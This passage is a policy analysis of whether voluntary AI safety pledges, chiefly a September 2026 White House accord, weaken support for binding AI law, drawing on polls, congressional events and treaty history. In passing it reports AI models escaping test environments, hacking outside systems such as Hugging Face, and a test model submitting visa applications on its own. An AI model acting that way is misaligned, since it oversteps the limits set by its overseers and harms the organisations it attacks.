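As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested whether telling people about an AI safety pledge reduces their support for a law. The closest is Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's environmental effects, and the positive account lowered support for regulation. So good news about AI can make people less supportive of rules, at least right after they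 read it. A pledge is different because people also learn from it that the companies see something to worry about.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which respondents imagined that their company's AI model had feelings, and some learned that the company had safeguards against the model's suffering. But respondents then said whether they supported the project, which is a different question from whether they wanted the government to regulate it.

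Ordinary surveys provide suggestive but mixed evidence on whether trust in companies reduces support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of strong regulation, but this link was no longer significant after accounting for how risky they thought AI was. We would expect this if trust makes AI seem safer and regulation therefore less necessary. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which surveyed people in seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulation. Respondents on average preferred government authority to private authority, although Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

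American voters prefer binding rules to voluntary ones when a pollster offers both. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by a group that favours AI regulation. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. In separate questions that mentioned no voluntary alternative, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 65% supported a formal review process. The questions differ too much to compare directly, but the results give no sign that offering a voluntary option draws many supporters away from mandatory measures.

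Losing two points from a majority that large would leave public opinion almost unchanged. If displacement is holding back AI law, it probably does so by affecting legislators and campaigners, or by reducing how much the public cares, which questions of this kind don't measure.

The same poll shows another way a moderate measure can defeat a strong one. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. Some voters may have ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last, so they chose the ban in one question and rejected it in the other without changing their minds. Whoever decides which options reach a vote can therefore affect the result without persuading anyone. But the moderate measure here was binding law, and the 22% support for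 voluntary review suggests that a pledge would draw far fewer voters away from a ban.

A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could tell one group about the White House accord of September 2026, tell a second group about the accord and the limits of its terms, and tell a third group nothing. They could then ask whether people support a specific bill and offer each person the chance to message their senator. Repeating the test with legislative staff would be harder but more valuable.

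### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

People who fear that partial measures end protest movements often point to the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In the 1950s, nuclear tests spread fallout around the world, and scientists found strontium-90 from it in milk and children's teeth. Protest groups such as SANE, founded in 1957, and Women Strike for Peace, founded in 1961, campaigned to end the tests. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still test underground.

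The treaty sharply reduced fallout, although France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. But the arms race continued, and the United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. This was partly because President Kennedy had promised his military chiefs a vigorous underground testing programme to win their support for the treaty.

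The protest movement then shrank. In "From Activism to Apathy" (1984), the historian Paul Boyer traced how Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980. He cited polls in which the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1964.

Boyer thought the treaty was one of several causes, because it made the danger seem smaller and moved the explosions out of sight. He also pointed to hopes for peaceful nuclear power, and to highly technical theories of deterrence that left ordinary people feeling that experts had the danger under control. He thought the Vietnam War also took up activists' energy. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a long history of the movement against the bomb, likewise gave weight to the treaty, Vietnam and the exhaustion of campaigners.

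The timing helps a little to separate these explanations. American combat troops didn't arrive in Vietnam in large numbers until 1965, so the war can't explain a fall in concern that had already happened by 1964, though it can help explain why concern didn't recover. The treaty fits the timing better, but so does the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, after which relations between the superpowers began to improve. Civil rights also dominated American politics in 1963 and 1964, and when a pollster asks for the single most urgent problem, more people naming one issue means fewer naming others.

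It is also unclear whether the treaty prevented a stronger one. The obvious alternative was a ban on all tests, but the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. The Senate approved the limited treaty by 80 votes to 19, well over the two-thirds it needed, but a full ban would have lost some of those votes. A full ban was therefore unlikely in 1963 even without the limited one. It is more plausible that the treaty prevented a full ban in the following decade, which a movement that had stayed large might have won, but nobody can say how likely that was. The superpowers went on testing underground until the early 1990s.

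The treaty probably contributed to the movement's decline, largely because it solved the problem that had led many people to join. Parents who had worried about strontium-90 in milk had much less to worry about. This makes the case a poor guide to AI pledges, which have removed little of the harm that worries people. A closer parallel would be a law that dealt with visible harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous advice to teenagers, but not the risk that developers lose control of their systems. Some of the public pressure might then disappear even though the larger danger remained.

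### Have AI pledges calmed the public?

The polls show little sign that the pledges made Americans less worried about AI, but can't rule it out. The Pew Research Center has asked the same question since 2021: whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Pew survey | More concerned | More excited | Main pledges since the previous survey |
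|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | None |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | First White House commitments |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | Later White House signers, Bletchley, Seoul |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | Safety frameworks around the Paris summit |

Nearly all the increase in concern came between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT spread and prominent researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction. Pew began its 2023 interviews ten days after the first White House announcement, so the pledge had little time to affect the answers. Concern then barely changed during two years of further pledges.

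A second comparison covers 2023 to 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 62% of people were concerned about AI and 21% were excited, in a YouGov poll that ended on 21 July 2023, the day of the first White House commitments. When the AI Policy Institute asked a similar question in June 2026, 56% were concerned and 18% were excited. Concern was six points lower after three years of pledges, but excitement was lower too, which we wouldn't expect if the pledges had reassured people. The two polls also used different panels of respondents, and six points is only slightly more than sampling error could produce.

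Support in polls can also fall for reasons unrelated to company pledges. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, found that support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons fell from 81% in 2024 to 74% in 2025. The main company pledges don't cover such weapons, so they probably didn't cause the drop. If support for AI safety law had fallen by a similar amount, many people would have been tempted to blame the pledges.

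Conversely, rising concern doesn't prove that displacement didn't happen. Suppose alarming news would have raised concern from 38% to 57%, but a pledge reassured some people and concern reached only 52%. Polls would show the 14-point rise but not the five points that the pledge removed. Similarly, the flat results since 2023 could mean that neither the news nor the pledges had much effect, or that their effects cancelled out.

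A pledge's effect on public opinion is hard to measure because companies and governments tend to make pledges when people are already alarmed. In September 2026, for example, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the chief executives' calls for a slowdown and the White House accord all came within three weeks. Polls taken before and after that month would measure the combined effect of everything that happened. To isolate the accord's effect, a pollster would need to interview the same people twice and compare those who had heard of it with similar people who hadn't.

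Americans seem suspicious of safety measures that come from the AI industry. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about regulations that AI companies had proposed. About 43% thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% mainly to protect the public. People this sceptical are unlikely to overestimate a voluntary pledge by much, but the third who weren't sure may be easier to reassure.

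Any of these polls could miss a decline like the one after 1963. Boyer's figures measured how many people considered nuclear war the most important problem, whereas the AI polls mostly measure whether people are worried or which policy they prefer. Someone can tell a pollster they want mandatory testing and never mention it to a politician. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that prediction about the country doesn't show how many would change their own vote over it.

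## Did the 2026 White House accord hold back federal law?

The White House accord of September 2026 probably didn't stop Congress from passing an AI safety law that year. The most promising Senate talks had stalled before the companies signed, and the politicians who doubted or opposed new laws had mostly taken those positions earlier. The accord could still make a law less likely in 2027 or 2028, but it's too early to tell.

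### What the companies signed

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed a one-page pact. It has two titles, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The first reflects Trump's order, signed the same day, that the federal government replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

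Under the accord, each company "should implement" four layers of control. Duball and Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describe them:

- Internal controls track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- Staff inside the company monitor safety and have enough authority to act.
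- Independent outsiders audit the company.
- An independent committee of the board reviews reports on the controls.

This goes a little further than the 2023 White House pledges, which covered model testing but not outside review of a company's controls as a whole. The accord is weak in other ways. It describes only in broad terms what an auditor should assess. The companies hire the auditors and don't have to publish what they find. Nobody enforces the accord, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. When reporters asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

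One line leaves room for something stronger. "Over time", the signers agreed, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The accord followed a summer in which AI models had repeatedly escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Duball traces the latest push for safety rules to one of these incidents, the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outsiders. Because alarm about AI was already high when the companies signed, the accord's effects are hard to separate from those of the incidents.

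### The Senate talks stalled first

In early September, three senators were still drafting the bill with the best prospects: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms that Reuters learned from people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block an unsafe model's release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators disagreed about who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

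The order of events matters a good deal here:

- Before the August recess, Cruz cancelled a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He said he wanted to focus on child safety.
- On 10 September, senators from both parties were preparing to introduce a safety bill as early as the following week, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.
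- On 15 September, Thune said he didn't know whether the bill would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no prospect of a vote in the time available. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) judged action before the November midterm elections unlikely.
- On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window before the midterms as "essentially shut".
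- By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported.
- At 4:43 a.m. on 29 September, hours before the White House meeting, Semafor published Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz and Klobuchar had told them that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election.

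Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties hadn't agreed. Any markup would now have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of a new Congress in January.

The negotiators had described the standstill before the signing, so the signing can't have caused it, but the expectation of a deal might have contributed. House Speaker Mike Johnson announced on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, so for two weeks any senator who wanted to avoid a hard decision could wait for the result. There is no direct evidence that anyone did. The disagreement over testing was already public by then, and Barrasso was complaining about the calendar the day Johnson made his announcement.

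On 4 August, the White House and the developers discussed an unpublished framework for reviewing models. If voluntary deals quickly reduced the Senate's interest in legislation, the bill should have lost momentum over the following weeks. It was gaining momentum five weeks later, but the comparison is rough, and the summer's hacking incidents could easily have outweighed any calming effect.

### How Congress used the accord on the day

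While Trump and Johnson had lunch with the executives, the Senate turned down a different bill. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked his colleagues to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects.

Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

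Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, warned against legislating hastily or without both parties, and described AI as a race with China. None of the reasons Roll Call reports involved the accord. His points about judges and state laws also match the draft that Reuters had described in mid-September, which let companies go to court and overrode state rules. Cruz apparently spoke before the White House released the accord's text.

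Johnson's comments fit the displacement argument much better. Johnson, who leads one chamber of Congress, was asked about a law as he spoke outside the White House after the lunch. He promised to "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation. Instead he praised the industry's voluntary pledge, which he called a "statement of principles", and its internal controls and outside review. Critics expect weak commitments to work this way, with politicians pointing to a pledge when asked about a law.

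But Johnson had said two weeks earlier that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". The accord gave him a better answer to reporters but didn't change what he wanted to do. The table uses the two Roll Call reports to compare what several politicians said in mid-September with what they said or did on 29 September.

| Politician | 14–15 September | 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnson, House Speaker | Companies can regulate themselves | Praised the industry's principles and promised no bill |
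| Donald Trump | AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president | Trusted the companies to police themselves, but signed a text that allows for later laws |
| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | Working towards a markup if both parties could agree | Still working on his own bill, and blocked Warner's |
| Thom Tillis, Republican senator | Industry should write rules first, and Congress could codify some | Companies should work out rules for themselves, perhaps with certification |
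| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | Wanted a federal programme to test advanced models | Called for mandatory testing before deployment |

None of these five moved away from legislation. If anything, Trump moved very slightly towards it. On 14 September he dismissed the need for any guardrails, and on 29 September he signed a statement saying that laws might eventually make sense. A later Congress could quote that statement back to him, though he continued to oppose legislation.

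First-day statements can't show whether a politician lost interest over the following months. The table also leaves out legislators who had no public position and might have been persuaded. Displacement would be most likely among them, because a senator who doesn't follow AI closely may know only that the companies and the President made some sort of deal.

### How much was there to displace?

Few people in Washington expected Congress to pass a law in 2026 anyway. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold in mid-September that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the lame duck. He planned to seek unanimous consent for a much smaller measure, an AI "kill switch" that the companies would control. Even a bill that passed both houses would have needed Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each.

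The earlier net-effect formula shows why this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress had a 5% chance of passing a strong law by the end of 2026, and that such a law would remove 40% of the risk. The expected benefit was then 2% of the risk, so no more than that could have been lost even if the accord had ended any chance of a law that year.

The stakes are higher in the next Congress. If the chance of a strong law in 2027 or 2028 is 30% without the accord and 25% with it, the expected loss is also 2% of the risk. Slightly lowering the chance of a law in the next Congress could therefore do as much damage as completely blocking one in 2026.

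### Two signers' readings, and a weak bill

The White House and Anthropic described the accord differently. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, posted that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but stressed to reporters that it was only "a start". If Sacks's view spreads among Republicans, the accord will become a reason not to legislate. Amodei's view implies that the accord should lead to something stronger, and Anthropic's lobbying is a fair test of how seriously he meant that.

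The first evidence was discouraging. In mid-October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. He warned that the draft could forestall stronger regulation when Congress seemed unusually open to it.

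If Hashim is right about the terms, that draft was more likely than the accord to displace a stronger law. Legislators who have voted for an AI law can truthfully say that Congress has dealt with AI, even if the law requires little, but that is hard to claim if they have only watched companies sign a pledge. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for considerably more, including a legal waiting period before companies use new models to build their successors.

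### The auditor deadlines

The accord did lead to firmer promises from the companies. In October the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, formally began work, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Clayton also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

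The task force's first official meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force instead asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models.

On 3 December, the task force and the six companies put dates on the accord. (The White House now lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the sixth company.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the schedule:

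| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting on compliance (a goal rather than a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

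These deadlines follow directly from the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of them as dates for "four central goals" of the nonbinding agreement. A promise that had no date gained one in about nine weeks, and anyone can check on New Year's Day whether it was kept, provided the companies disclose whom they've hired.

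The incidents also played a part. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force first acted after a test model at Anthropic submitted visa applications. Its leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such events. An administration this worried about runaway models might have demanded audits without any accord. But the companies had already accepted the idea of audits in September, so officials could move straight to asking when they would happen.

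The new promises are more precise but no more enforceable. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit. The White House says only that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments, and nobody has defined the "critical areas" where the controls are supposed to monitor a model's behaviour.

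The companies will probably meet most of these deadlines, because hiring an auditor is cheap and not hiring one would be embarrassing. But the Seoul safety frameworks and outside certification in the chemical industry suggest that meeting a formal requirement may change little. The auditors' value will depend on what the companies let them examine and what happens if they find something alarming.

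The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which dates from the first round of pledges. This is a modest stepping-stone effect, since the earlier pledge helped produce an organisation that the later one relies on.

### Stronger bills after the accord

More and stronger bills followed the accord, which suggests that it had not satisfied Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills in early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

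| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |

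Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. It's also the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly. The Commerce Department's AI testing body, CAISI, could limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of the work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

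The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could halt dangerous models almost immediately. If the bill became law in January 2027, companies wouldn't have to follow most of it until July 2028. Several of the forecasters discussed earlier expect AI to match the best human AI researchers before then.

### What produced the stronger bills?

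The sponsors of the proposed AI safety legislation say they are responding to AI incidents. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), dated 19 November, doesn't mention the accord. Don Beyer cites "recent AI incidents" and warnings from experts. Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. The three representatives released a full discussion draft on 2 December, according to a notice from Targeted News Service.

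Jacobs also said that "no industry gets to police itself", which sounds like a reply to Trump's praise for the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord may have helped by giving her something to argue against, but Democrats hardly needed it for that. On 15 September, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was already telling colleagues to stop saying "the industry can do what it wants".

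The main ideas in the bills are also older than the accord. In their letter of 16 September, ARI and its allies asked the Senate for mandatory government standards, independent evaluation of models, and freedom for states to go further. All three are in the SAFE AI Act. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts as the reason to act. Saxena had described a bill with outside audits and incident reporting nearly two weeks before the companies signed. So the accord didn't introduce independent audits to Congress, although it may make it harder for the six signers to argue that audits are unworkable.

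The midterms help explain both why Congress was quiet before November and why the bills drafted afterwards are ambitious. Before the election, Congress had little time left, and neither party had settled on a plan. Democrats will take control of Congress in January. Bills that haven't passed by then will expire, so the December drafts are mostly starting points for negotiations in the new Congress.

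The changes to the FRONTIER Act fit this explanation. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early version by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. That version would have overridden state laws for three years, which later put off some Democrats and safety advocates. Trahan's revised version keeps stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally signed on, though the two are still talking. Democrats who are about to run Congress have less reason to give up state laws in exchange for Republican votes. That could produce stronger bills without making a law more likely, because Trump can still veto them.

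The MONITOR Act may be a stepping-stone case, but it builds on the government's informal reviews of models, which began before the accord. Hashim and colleagues say that the act's approval system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Hawley's testing bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal builds on the same reviews. Hawley said in September that he was glad the administration was doing some of this informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it".

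### What evidence would decide it?

The accord might have weakened support for a law even though the bills got stronger. Without it, perhaps five Republicans would have backed the SAFE AI Act instead of one, and the Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar bill might have come back after the election. That bill isn't among the three that Transformer counted in December, but the disagreement over testing could explain its absence just as well as the accord could.

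The drafts of that Senate bill would be especially informative. The negotiators had been arguing about who should test models, and the accord lets companies hire their own auditors, which suits them. If drafts from before 29 September assigned testing to government experts and later ones assigned it to auditors chosen by the companies, the accord probably weakened the bill. A draft that kept government testing and added the accord's board committees would suggest that the accord had helped.

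Researchers could also compare bills on frontier safety, which the accord covers, with bills on subjects it doesn't cover, such as chatbots that harm children. Both kinds face the same calendar, President and party leaders. If Republican support for frontier bills fell after September while support for child safety bills held steady, that would be decent evidence of displacement. The comparison would be imperfect because news about hacking affects the two subjects differently.

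The companies' behaviour in 2027 will be easier to observe. They could ask Congress to write the four layers into law, as the accord allows, or cite their new auditors at a hearing as proof that the SAFE AI Act is unnecessary. Lobbying letters should show which they choose, and legislators' votes and stated reasons would help show whether the lobbying worked.

If a company hasn't hired an auditor by 31 December, the task force could publicly name it and ask Congress for the power to make it hire one. The task force could also quietly extend the deadline, in which case the accord would let the administration claim it had acted while requiring little of the companies.

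## Do weak treaties grow into strong ones?

It may be years before anyone can tell whether the White House accord leads to a law. Older treaties have a mixed record of growing stronger. Governments went from an ozone agreement with no limits to a complete phase-out of the main chemicals in less than eight years. The climate treaties have a very similar design but have achieved much less. Governments still have no way of checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons after half a century. The outcome seems to depend mostly on how much it cost to comply and whether countries lost anything by staying out.

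### How the ozone treaties became stricter

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Experts from 32 countries met to discuss the problem in 1977, and the UN Environment Programme authorised treaty talks in 1981, according to a timeline by SESMAD, a database of environmental case studies.

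The talks produced the Vienna Convention of March 1985. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains that its members agreed to take "appropriate" measures without specifying any. They also agreed to cooperate on research and share information, and they could add protocols with real obligations later. The table shows how the limits on the main CFCs changed for developed countries.

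| Agreement | Limit on the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Vienna, March 1985 | None |
| Montreal, September 1987 | A freeze at 1986 levels, then 20% below them from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998 |
| London, June 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

The London amendment also added other ozone-destroying chemicals to the list and gave developing countries until 2010 to eliminate CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency expects the ozone layer to heal fully around the middle of this century.

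New evidence about the ozone layer explains part of this change. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna signing, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen far below what anyone had predicted. News of an ozone "hole" increased the pressure for an international ban, according to Capital Chemist. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists were still debating the cause of the hole. By March 1988 they had much stronger evidence against CFCs, and that month DuPont, the largest manufacturer, announced that it would stop making them.

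DuPont had already backed international limits, largely because of American law. The United States had restricted some uses of CFCs before any treaty existed, which pushed companies to look for substitutes, and stricter national rules seemed inevitable. DeSombre argues that American companies preferred a uniform international rule to a strict one that applied only to them. Companies with substitutes to sell could also expect new customers abroad. DuPont and its British rival ICI then helped shape governments' negotiating positions, as Falkner (2005) notes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. So binding national law helped produce the strong treaty. This fits the economic models in which companies offer more when a law looks likely.

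Other countries had reasons to join too. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, partly to stop manufacturers from moving their factories outside the treaty, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing suppliers and customers. From 1990, richer members also promised to pay into a fund that would help poorer ones switch to other chemicals. At its third meeting, the fund's committee rejected every work programme from the agencies that were to carry out the projects, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped.

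The protocol's rules also made the limits easy to tighten. A two-thirds majority could bring forward the phase-out of a chemical already on the list. Six months after formal notice, the decision bound every member, including those that hadn't voted for it. According to DeSombre, many of the most dramatic changes to the timetable came about this way. Adding a new chemical still required each country to ratify the change.

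### What did the Vienna Convention contribute?

DeSombre believes that the weak convention helped governments reach a stronger agreement, and reach it sooner, than if they had waited until they could agree on serious cuts. They could not have settled everything in 1985 or even 1987, so they needed somewhere to start.

However, the convention did not cause the discovery of the ozone hole, the American restrictions or the search for substitutes. Without it, governments would probably still have opened talks soon after May 1985. The convention gave them a head start, because they already had a legal framework and had agreed in a separate resolution to aim for a protocol by 1987. That might have saved a year or two, but nobody can measure it.

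The convention is also unlikely to have displaced anything stronger. Negotiators had tried to agree on binding limits in 1985 and failed. The United States and its allies wanted to ban CFC sprays, which several of them had already restricted at home, while the European Community wanted to cap production capacity at a level that left its factories room to grow. Each side proposed a rule it could easily follow, and they could agree only on the Vienna Convention. The convention also didn't remove a visible harm and lead campaigners to stop, as the Limited Test Ban Treaty may have done. It probably affected when a strong ozone treaty arrived more than whether one did.

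### Why high compliance may mean little

Researchers dispute the depth of the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues, who proposed judging treaties by their depth, cite the economist Scott Barrett's view that the protocol may have added little to what countries would have done without it. They also cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that it only recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. These doubts apply mainly to the original limits and are less convincing for the later phase-out, which covered countries like China and India that had expected to use more CFCs as they grew richer.

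Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars who had noticed that countries usually comply with treaties, even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to cut the music budget. She attends concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse much less, and in a neighbouring district that has made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either place and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

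Governments similarly choose which treaties to sign, so we can't tell from a high compliance rate whether they would keep a demanding treaty. This selection problem affects any attempt to judge a set of commitments by how many the signers kept.

Downs and colleagues use a simple model to show why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries have tariffs of 100% and consider a treaty to lower them. The deeper the cut, the more each country can gain by cheating while the other complies. To deter this, each threatens to return to high tariffs if the other cheats. A threat to do so for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even a threat to do so forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%. The countries would not keep to a deeper cut unless their incentives changed.

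Some arms control agreements have been shallow. SALT II, for example, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, roughly as both sides had already planned. But in trade, stronger enforcement accompanied deeper cooperation. Under GATT, the old trade agreement, members used authorised sanctions only once, partly because a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When members agreed to remove more trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization and made authorisation of sanctions almost automatic. This change took nearly half a century, and it has been partly reversed because the United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges for years.

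Compliance with rules on oil pollution improved when governments adopted a rule that was more demanding but much easier to check and enforce. From 1954, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but ships exceeded the limits by roughly three to thirty times. In 1978 governments agreed to require tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet nearly all owners installed them. An inspector in port can easily see whether a ship has the right tanks, and a port could detain a ship without the proper certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day.

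Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some nuclear treaties at the end of the Cold War required large cuts with little provision for enforcement, though the Soviet Union was changing so quickly that it might have made many of those cuts anyway. They also think changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. The ozone treaties support this, since good substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals made companies less tempted to cheat.

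### Why the climate treaties have achieved less

The climate convention that governments adopted in 1992 closely resembled the Vienna Convention. It set general aims, provided for regular meetings and left firm limits to later agreements. Developed countries were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but this target was not binding.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for developed countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Developing countries had no limits. The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far above its target. All the remaining countries met their obligations for the first period, though some bought credits for cuts made elsewhere. Russia and much of eastern Europe needed to do very little because their industries had collapsed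 after 1990. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012, so full compliance is weak evidence of what Kyoto achieved.

Nearly every country promised to limit its emissions under the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each chose its own target. Countries have to report their progress and submit new targets every five years, but they face no penalty for missing their targets. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

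Annual fossil carbon dioxide emissions were roughly 23 billion tonnes in 1992, 24 billion in 1997, 35 billion in 2015 and 38 billion in 2025. They grew by about 2% a year between the 1992 climate convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement, and by less than 1% a year in the following decade. The Paris Agreement may have contributed to the slowdown, but cheaper solar and wind power and slower growth in China also contributed. Governments also subsidised clean energy for reasons unrelated to the agreement, such as reducing their dependence on imported fuel.

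Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to get countries to join, comply and make deep cuts, and that solving one of these problems tends to make another worse. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. But it could avoid this by leaving the treaty or by negotiating an easier target for that period. A harsher penalty would have given countries more reason not to join.

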